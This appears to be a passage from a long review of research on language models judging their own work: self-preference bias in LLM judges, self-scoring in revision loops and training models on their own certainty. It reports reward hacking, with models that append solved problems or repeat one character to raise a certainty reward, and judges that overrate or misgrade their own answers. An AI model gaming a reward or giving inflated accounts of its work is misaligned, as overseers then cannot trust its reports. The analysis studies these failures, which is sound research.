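Two studies from 2024, both of models that are now old, proposed different causes of self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized news articles. The researchers then showed each model pairs of unlabeled summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person, and asked it to choose the better one. In a separate prompt, they asked it which one it had written. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged each model's answer probabilities across both orders.

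The study had no independent measure of quality. But for every pair of models, the average probabilities that each gave its own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. As in the debates, at least one of the two must have overrated itself.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The other two models they tested were less accurate, but training on 500 examples raised both above 90%. Models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. The researchers take this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved it. However, the training also made the models' probabilities more extreme. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own summary, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which was better, the more extreme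 probabilities would raise both scores without either causing the other.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr),$$

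where $P$ is the probability that the judge gives each token. A model's own replies usually have low perplexity for that model, because they consist of tokens it was likely to write.

One study compared the votes of six open models with those of people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies to the same message. It sorted the pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Four of the six models favored the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four voted much the same way whether or not one of the replies was their own, so their self-preference can be explained without assuming that they recognize their own writing.

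GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score in the study, but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities, so they couldn't test their explanation on it. The score also exaggerates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 94.5% of those pairs but in only 42.5% of the other 278. Wataoka and colleagues report the difference, 0.52, as its bias. But a judge that ignored quality and picked GPT-4's reply at random 88% of the time, about as often as people did, would score 0.75. In total, GPT-4 chose its own reply 2,012 times, only 52 more than people did. The same calculation pushes scores below zero for weak models, whose replies usually lose.

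### How much of the preference is deserved

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems (MATH500), MMLU questions and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o.

Models that solved more problems voted for their own answers more often, and they were also better judges. When exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own answer on MATH500 were correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still voted for it 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

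These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 1,000 comparisons, and the judge's own answer is right in 960 of them. If it votes for itself in 940 of those and in 34 of the other 40, 96.5% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it chooses its own answer in 85% of the comparisons where that answer is wrong. If it always voted for itself, 96% of its votes would still be correct. The share of correct votes therefore mostly measures how good the model is at the task rather than how fairly it judges.

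Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely to favor their own wrong answers, especially on mathematics and MMLU. They describe this as overconfidence, but it could also arise without any bias toward the model's own work. A strong model's few mistakes are probably on harder problems, where it may reach the same wrong answer again when it judges. It would then reject another model's correct answer, and it would favor the wrong answer even if another model had written it.

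### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and found other models that had got them wrong too. The judge compared its own wrong answer with a right one, and then another model's wrong answer with the same right one. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, its self-preference on a question is

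$$\Delta=s(\text{own wrong answer})-s(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

A judge that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one should do equally badly in both comparisons. For open-ended tasks, which have no right answer, the researchers reused data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), with three uninvolved models voting on which answer was better.

The table shows some of the results on MMLU. The middle column is the first figure minus the reported difference.

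| Judge | Probability given to own wrong answer | To another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

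Roytburg and colleagues conclude that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. That figure matches the simple average of the percentage reductions in self-preference across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset that don't involve news summaries. In these combinations, judges gave their own wrong answers an average probability of about 39% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so an average bias of about five percentage points remains.

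The percentage makes the correction look more complete than it is. It counts all the probability given to a wrong answer as measured bias, so a judge that guessed every time would have a bias of 50% before the correction and none after it. Negative results also offset positive ones. Llama 3.2 3B's result on MMLU, for example, counts as a reduction of 167%. The largest models on that test kept much more than a tenth of their measured bias, with 31% remaining for Qwen2.5 72B and 36% for Llama 3.3 70B. About half of all the results were still statistically significant.

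The result for news summaries was the opposite of the 2024 study's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 assigned 18 to 23 points less probability to their own inferior summaries than to other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgment. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that these models unfairly favored their own summaries.

The bias that remains on other tasks may have a cause other than authorship. A judge could favor its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when grading, while the other model made a different mistake. But the results were similar, though less precise, when the researchers used only answers that were wrong in the same way. Familiar phrasing is harder to rule out as a cause, because the test doesn't match the answers for perplexity.

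The study also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, having judges reason before they vote. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favored their own wrong answers less when they did this, and that models trained to reason at length favored them least. With the new baseline, ordinary step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in others, including several Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues didn't retest the models trained to reason at length.

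### Judges that underrate themselves

Human ratings provide another way to allow for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers for qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to a source text. Trained human raters scored the same answers. In simplified form, the researchers modeled the score from judge $j$ as

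$$\text{score}=a_j+\beta_j\,(\text{human score})+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]+\text{error}.$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. The term $a_j$ accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Self-bias is $\gamma_j$, which is how much higher a judge scores its own answer than an equally good answer from an unrelated model.

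GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias, while two older Claude models had almost none. Llama 3 8B had significantly negative self-bias, mainly because it gave its own answers low scores for faithfulness even though human raters saw little difference between the models. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites later work that found the same kind of preference when judges grade against a rubric.

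The self-bias was small, but so were the differences between the models. Most averages lay between 0.90 and 1. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was 0.02, about the size of the self-bias, so the bias could change which of them ranks first.

Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. If the ratings are noisy, the formula doesn't correct enough for quality, so a strong model's $\gamma_j$ includes some of the credit its answers deserve. A weak model's $\gamma_j$ would be too low for the same reason. The raters' agreement was only modest after correction for chance, and Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest models. However, the researchers found much the same pattern when they replaced the human ratings with scores from other families of models.

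### Scoring and revising in a loop

A biased grade does more harm when it decides which answer the model keeps. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a model writes an answer, lists its errors, revises it and scores the revision. The model keeps the revision only if the score has improved. They measured bias as the average self-score minus the average true score, which is also how overconfidence is calculated.

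Their main task was translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models of that period. A perfect translation scored 0, and a translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. As a stand-in for true scores, they used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one, and converted its results to the same scale.

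Over ten rounds of revision, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores, but the translations' BLEURT scores did not improve. The rise in self-scores is expected, because the loop discards any revision that the model scores lower. One human annotator scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after the loop, and also found no measurable improvement. Measured against this annotator's scores, the models' bias toward their own translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

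In one example, the Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both the model and the annotator scored −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had changed this to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". It now gave itself a perfect score of 0, while the annotator still gave it −11.

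The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure, so the models may have mistaken better style for better translation. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers asked three models to paraphrase a separate system's translations in the models' own style, without trying to improve them. Translation quality fell, but the models treated the paraphrases as improvements.

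Repeated grading and revision helped more when the model could easily check whether it had met the goal. In a task where the text had to include about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 covered them all in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% by the fifth round, after which it stopped improving. Its estimate of its own success rose faster than its actual success.

### What happens when a model picks its best answer

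Some training methods have a model write several answers, score them and learn from the ones it scored highest. Xu and colleagues tested the selection step on Yoruba translations, without doing the training. The table shows by how many points the models overrated the translations they selected.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
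| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

An increase of this kind doesn't require growing favoritism. Suppose a model scores $k$ equally good translations, and each score is too high by $b$ points plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model picks the highest score, which probably has a large positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average overestimate for the selected translation is

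$$b+m_k\,\sigma,$$

where $m_k$ is 0 for one translation, about 1.03 for four and about 2.07 for 32. The overestimate grows with $k$ even if $b$ is zero. But the first row of the table involves no selection, so the models overrated their translations from the start.

Selection can still improve the result if the translations differ in quality. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of their true quality, and $\rho$ the correlation between that quality and the model's scores. If both follow a bell curve, the average gain in quality is

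$$\rho\,m_k\,\sigma_q.$$

The constant $b$ does not appear because overestimating every option equally doesn't change which one the model picks, as with the paid contracts. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, greatly overestimated its chances on terminal tasks but still solved more of them by choosing among its own attempts.

Training the model on the selected answers could worsen the problem by teaching it to produce the kinds of answers it overrates. Rewards based on a model's own certainty, discussed in the next section, carry a similar risk.

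Xu and colleagues found that model size was one of two factors that reduced the bias in revision loops. The bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing. This shows that the larger model resisted the bias better when grading its own work, but it does not necessarily mean its translations were better.

Outside feedback did improve the translations. A separate program, InstructScore, compared each draft with a correct human translation and identified the location, type and severity of the errors. With this feedback, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily, as measured by BLEURT. In the example about the mice, GPT-4 produced an almost perfect translation after two revisions, with a human score of −1. It could evidently fix its errors once they were pointed out. But InstructScore only works where a correct translation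 already exists.

### Models that write their own tests

Wenda Xu, who led that study, later studied models that write a test as well as grade it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages in each of Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated the passages into English, and the model that wrote each set scored the translations. The researchers converted the scores to ranks from 1 (best) to 3.

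| Translations by | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. The study defines self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favored itself. Claude's was −0.55, GPT-4.1's −0.29 and Gemini's −0.26. A model's figure can also reflect its rivals' bias, because a rival that ranks itself too high lowers the others' ranks.

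Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote the passages in English and translated them into the other language.

| Translation | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Bemba | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Bemba to English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| English to Aymara | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Aymara to English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |

Under the proposed mechanism, all three models write varied passages in English, but a model writing in a language it handles poorly uses a narrow set of words and patterns, which differ from one model to another. It can then translate its own odd passages better than the other models can, and it may also favor familiar patterns when it grades.

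Several results support the first part of this account. Each model's Bemba and Aymara passages resembled one another more than they resembled other models' passages, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's passages contained heavy repetition, and Gemini translated these passages better than the other models did. The researchers also compared each model's 50 most repetitive passages with its 50 most varied ones, using an independent program to score the translations. With the varied passages, self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude.

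Narrow or odd patterns in the models' own writing can't explain the bias in grading, however, because the bias also appeared when the models graded translations of passages that people had written. Self-bias was strong for translations from Bemba and Aymara into English (−0.30 for Gemini and Claude, −0.44 for GPT-4.1) and weak or absent in the other direction.

A simpler explanation is that a model misreads a passage in a language it knows poorly when translating it, then misreads it the same way when grading, so it accepts its own wrong translation and marks down another model's correct one. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the direction of translation matters, since the models understand an English passage well enough to notice when a translation changes its meaning.

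## Attempts to improve answers by raising a model's confidence

In the paid contracts, an overestimate could help only by leading an overcautious model to accept work it would otherwise decline. A stronger claim is that confidence improves the work itself. Someone who expects to succeed may try for longer, and someone who trusts an answer may submit it instead of doubting it until time runs out.

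Language models can fail because they are underconfident. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, working out the product of eight sines. It had the right answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, but it began checking the result by another method and reached its 3,072-token limit before submitting anything. It would have got the question right if it had been more confident.

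### Optimism in people

In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) tested whether optimism improves people's performance. In one experiment, 102 volunteers practiced guessing ages from photographs. The researchers then told some of them, chosen at random, that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the others 30%. The first group expected to score 66% but scored 42.7%, and the second expected 44% but scored 39.4%.

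That difference is not statistically significant, though a test of this size can't rule out a benefit of up to about nine points. Other volunteers, who could win a prize for accurate predictions, expected the optimistic group to score 60.7%. Tenney and colleagues report in their own summary of the research that people made optimistic about a Where's Waldo puzzle searched for longer but didn't find Waldo more often.

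Volunteers in an earlier experiment recommended a belief about eight points above the true chance of success for someone who needed motivation to work hard. They recommended a belief close to the truth if the person still had to make decisions based on that chance. The contractor models had to make such a decision, so their losses don't show whether confidence helps once the work has begun.

### Encouragement and expert roles in prompts

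The simplest way to try to raise a model's confidence is to encourage it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a set of 11 short additions to a prompt, in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. One addition told the model to believe in its abilities, and another stressed that the answer mattered to the user's career. They report an average relative gain of 8% on 24 simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

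The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the BIG-Bench scores put random guessing at zero, so a model that rises from 2 points to 4.3 has gained 115%. Some of the additions also expressed doubt, such as by asking if the model was sure, so the averages don't isolate the effect of encouragement.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested a related technique on newer models in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton School. They gave six models graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with and without an instruction to act as an expert, such as a physicist. An expert role that matched the subject had no significant effect on accuracy, except in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model to act as someone with little knowledge, such as a toddler, generally lowered accuracy. This difference makes sense because a model can play a toddler by leaving out what it knows, but playing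 a physicist doesn't teach it any physics. Neither study measured confidence, so the prompts may not have raised it.

### Certainty as a training reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards a model for matching the correct answer. In 2025, several groups instead rewarded models for their own certainty, so training did not require knowing the correct answers.

They took certainty from the probabilities a model gives to tokens, not from its stated confidence. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy at that position is

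$$H(p_t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a reply of $T$ tokens for low average entropy:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t).$$

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a different measure, called self-certainty:

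$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}=-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr).$$

The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model's choices become more definite. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the many unlikely ones.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lowered entropy in three ways. As the paper's abstract explains, they used negative entropy as a reward, trained a model directly to lower the entropy of its own outputs, and adjusted a model's probabilities while it wrote, with no training at all. *No Free Lunch* also tests a reward adapted from this work, the average log probability of the tokens in the reply:

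$$r_{\text{reply}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$.

The rest of the training is standard. Zhao and colleagues had the model write seven solutions to each problem and scored them all. Solution $i$ then received an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_7)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_7)},$$

and the update made solutions with a positive advantage more likely. A solution therefore has to be more certain than the others for the same problem, whether or not it is right. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

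### How more certainty can raise accuracy

A model can gain accuracy this way without learning anything new. Suppose it answers ten questions by sampling, so that it gives each possible answer as often as that answer's probability. On seven questions, the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and is the most likely one. On the other three, the right answer has a probability of 0.35 and comes second to a wrong one. A single sample is right

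$$\frac{7\times0.40+3\times0.35}{10}=38.5\%$$

of the time.

Training can raise a model's accuracy and its overconfidence together. Suppose it moves all the probability on each question to the answer that was already most likely. The model then gets the same seven questions right every time, so its accuracy rises to 70%. But its confidence is now 100% on every question, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

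The original model could also have scored 70% if someone had taken its most likely answer to each question. If the three of these answers that were wrong each had a probability of 0.45, the model's average confidence in all its most likely answers would have been 41.5%, or 28.5 points below its accuracy. Training would then have replaced underconfidence with overconfidence of about the same size, and accuracy would have been no higher than from taking the most likely answers.

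If $F$ is the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's favorite, and $\bar p$ is the average probability of the right answer, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=F-\bar p,\qquad \text{overconfidence afterwards}=1-F.$$

On a harder set of ten questions with the proportions reversed, the model's most likely answer is right on only three. A single sampled answer is right 36.5% of the time. Moving all the probability to the most likely answers lowers accuracy to 30% and leaves the model overconfident by 0.70.

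Raising a model's confidence also removes the benefit of sampling more than once. On a question where the right answer has a probability of 0.35, at least one of eight samples from the original model would be right 97% of the time, but after training every sample would give the same wrong answer.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions under which lowering a model's entropy can improve its answers. The model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the kind of question it faces. A model could meet both conditions on familiar problems but fail the second on unfamiliar ones.

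### Results on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 competition problems without the answers, and compared them with models trained using the answers. They tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting what a program will output (CRUXEval). The two coding tests were unlike the training problems.

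| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| | Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| | Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Before training | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
| | Correct answers | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| | Self-certainty | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |
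| Llama 3.2 3B (chat) | Before training | 68.8% | 43.6% | 10.6% | 26.5% |
| | Correct answers | 71.4% | 49.4% | 12.7% | 26.6% |
| | Self-certainty | 72.3% | 47.6% | 13.4% | 29.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Before training | 69.1% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 23.8% |
| | Correct answers | 71.0% | 37.4% | 2.8% | 21.8% |
| | Self-certainty | 71.0% | 37.2% | 2.8% | 21.5% |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, and sometimes slightly better. Zhao and colleagues also claim that it carries over better to code, but their evidence comes mainly from Qwen2.5 3B. In the other models, the advantage nearly vanished on LiveCodeBench. But on CRUXEval, it was about three to eight points in every model except OLMo.

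The training also raised self-certainty overall. On MATH500, self-certainty separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than after training on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask the model to state its confidence, so their results don't show whether it would also have given users higher or more accurate estimates.

Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded low entropy in six chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the questions they tested it on, without the answers. They also trained models with a reward only for putting the answer in the required format, because a model can lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong place. The table averages their results over the six models.

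| Test | Before training | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| MATH500 | 58.9% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| AMC (high-school competition) | 31.5% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| AIME (harder competition) | 7.2% | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 23.5% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Average accuracy across all five tests rose by 5.7 points with the entropy reward and 2.8 points with the format reward. Better formatting could therefore account for about half the gain from the entropy reward, but probably not all of it.

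For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, they also compared other rewards. Rewards assigned by a coin flip raised its average score from 50.2% to 52.8%, as much as the format reward did. The entropy reward raised it to 57.7%, self-certainty to 55.5%, and a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers to 55.9%. Entropy's lead came from AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four tests, entropy and majority agreement both averaged about 65%.

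A majority reward pushes a model towards its most common answer, as in the ten-question example, and the similar scores suggest that the entropy reward does much the same. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested their models by sampling, so some of the gain might have been available without training, by choosing each model's most common answer. Zhao and colleagues instead took the most likely token at every step. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but majority voting could still account for some of their gain, because the most likely next token doesn't always lead to the most common final answer. Comparing the trained models with a majority vote by the untrained ones would show how much the training adds.

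The results of Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that raising a model's certainty brings out abilities it already has. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the entropy reward matched or beat versions trained on 60,000 labeled examples. Their training-free method let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. That method leaves the model unchanged, so the gains can't come from new learning.

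### Declines with further training

Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of training on several Qwen models and tested them every 20 steps. The table shows some of their scores on MATH500.

| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (chat) | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
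| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance rises early in training and then falls below its starting point. This happened to Qwen2.5 3B, but the chat version declined from the start and the mathematics model kept improving. They attribute the difference partly to entropy at the start of training. Chat versions begin with low entropy, so training has less uncertainty to remove. Among blends of the original and chat versions of one model, those with higher starting entropy generally improved more, which supports this explanation.

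Zhang and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5 3B's replies on MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers | All in wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 2 |

In the first 20 steps, the score improved by 28 questions although the model found two fewer right answers, so the gain came entirely from changes in format. By step 40, the model found about a tenth fewer right answers than at the start. The paper gives the last total of right answers as 235, but its breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.

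The token limit probably explains much of Qwen3 4B's large gain with the entropy reward. Before training, the model scored 59% on MATH500, with replies limited to 3,072 tokens, and 50% on the much harder 2025 AIME problems, with a limit of 20,480. A model that good at AIME should do far better on MATH500 unless many of its replies are cut off. After 80 training steps, its MATH500 score had risen to 79%, but its AIME score had fallen to 31%. Training may have taught the model to finish sooner and take less care on hard problems, but this evidence is suggestive at best, because the AIME set is small and the fall amounts to only about five problems.

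An algebra question shows how training with the entropy reward can go wrong. Qwen3 1.7B had to find the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking until it ran out of tokens. After 40 training steps, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80, it set the problem up correctly but added the terms wrongly and submitted −5x + 3 without checking.

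Zhang and colleagues call that last stage overconfidence, meaning that the model settles on an answer too early. They didn't compare an estimate of success with the actual success rate. Their evidence is that the share of words such as "but", "wait" and "check" in Qwen3 1.7B's replies fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. In Tsui's experiments, adding such words made models correct errors in their own replies. Losing them could therefore cause the decline in scores, but their share also fell during the first 20 steps, when scores were rising.

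### Ways to raise the reward without better answers

A model can also become more certain by writing something easy. Zhao and colleagues tried scoring self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. This raised the average certainty and made replies much longer, and accuracy collapsed. It didn't happen when the current version of the model did the scoring.

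The entropy reward failed more completely in a test with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which often repeated itself even before training. Repetitive text is very predictable and so has low entropy. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

The two groups disagree about which reward is safer. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, its accuracy stayed near its peak for two passes through the data with self-certainty as the reward, but declined with entropy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, and with self-certainty its score had fallen well below its starting point by step 80. Their Qwen3 models did better with entropy. The published settings are similar, so small differences in the set-up may matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues' original settings failed on larger Qwen models, and training worked only after they simplified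 the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions per problem.

This sensitivity weakens the method's main attraction, that it doesn't require known answers. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, so a developer needs at least some questions with known answers to decide when to stop training.

### Weak baselines and one model family

Some of the reported gains may come from starting scores that were too low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved reasoning. The seven papers had understated the models' starting scores, and Chandak and colleagues found no improvement over the starting scores that others had reported for the same models.

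*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that rewarding Qwen2.5 7B when its answers to a question agreed in meaning raised its MMLU-Pro score from 32.1% to 50.1%. But Zhao and colleagues measured the same model at 49.7% before any training. Nearly all of the 18-point gain could therefore come from the first paper's way of prompting the untrained model or reading its answers.

Gains are also easy to show when training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, because its developer already offers a chat version that performs better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training on self-certainty raised Qwen2.5 3B to 79.2% on GSM8K and 61.2% on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues measured the ordinary chat version at 86.0% and 63.6%, and found that raising its certainty made it worse.

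Prabhudesai and colleagues seem to have taken the objection seriously. They started from chat versions, added the comparison with a format reward, and thanked Chandak and two others for advice on evaluation. Their gains are smaller than many of the others but harder to dismiss. However, one sentence in their paper still describes the Qwen mathematics models' starting scores as often "zero or near zero", although their table gives 74% and 83% on MATH500.

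Another objection is that most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, whose training data may have included the test problems or similar ones. More certainty could then be helping them recall answers. The gains in Llama, Mistral and OLMo suggest this isn't the full explanation. OLMo is the most useful case because its training data is public, and self-certainty raised its MATH500 score by seven points. But the method isn't reliable outside Qwen. It didn't improve the original version of Llama 3.2 3B, which started near zero on the same problems.

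*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, addresses the possibility of memorized answers more directly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data from which they had removed the test problems. They then lowered its entropy for about ten steps, using a single question without its answer. They report substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding. Memorized answers are an unlikely cause because the test problems weren't in the training data. One question also can't teach a model much mathematics, so the gains probably come from making better use of what it had already learned.

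The gains may not always depend on greater certainty. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which training Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B to be less certain, by rewarding higher entropy, improved its score on MATH500 by 27.4%. If a model improves whether training makes it more or less certain, some of the gain must come from something else, such as learning to finish its answers in the right format.

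Newer methods often use certainty alongside correct answers rather than in place of them. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, some reward only answers that pass a check, and use entropy to choose training examples or adjust the size of each update. Others also reward accurate confidence. Zhao and colleagues tried simpler ways of combining a reward for self-certainty with one for correct answers. Averaging the two rewards gave Qwen2.5 3B 63.2% on MATH500, slightly worse than rewarding correct answers alone. One training pass rewarding self-certainty followed by one rewarding correct answers gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes rewarding correct answers. The difference is 14 questions out of 500, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

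## Training for accurate confidence, tested on unfamiliar tasks

Rewarding a model for its own certainty raises its confidence whether it is right or wrong. Most reinforcement learning on reasoning instead rewards correct answers, which doesn't teach a model to express doubt either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual ways of scoring models favor confident guesses. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

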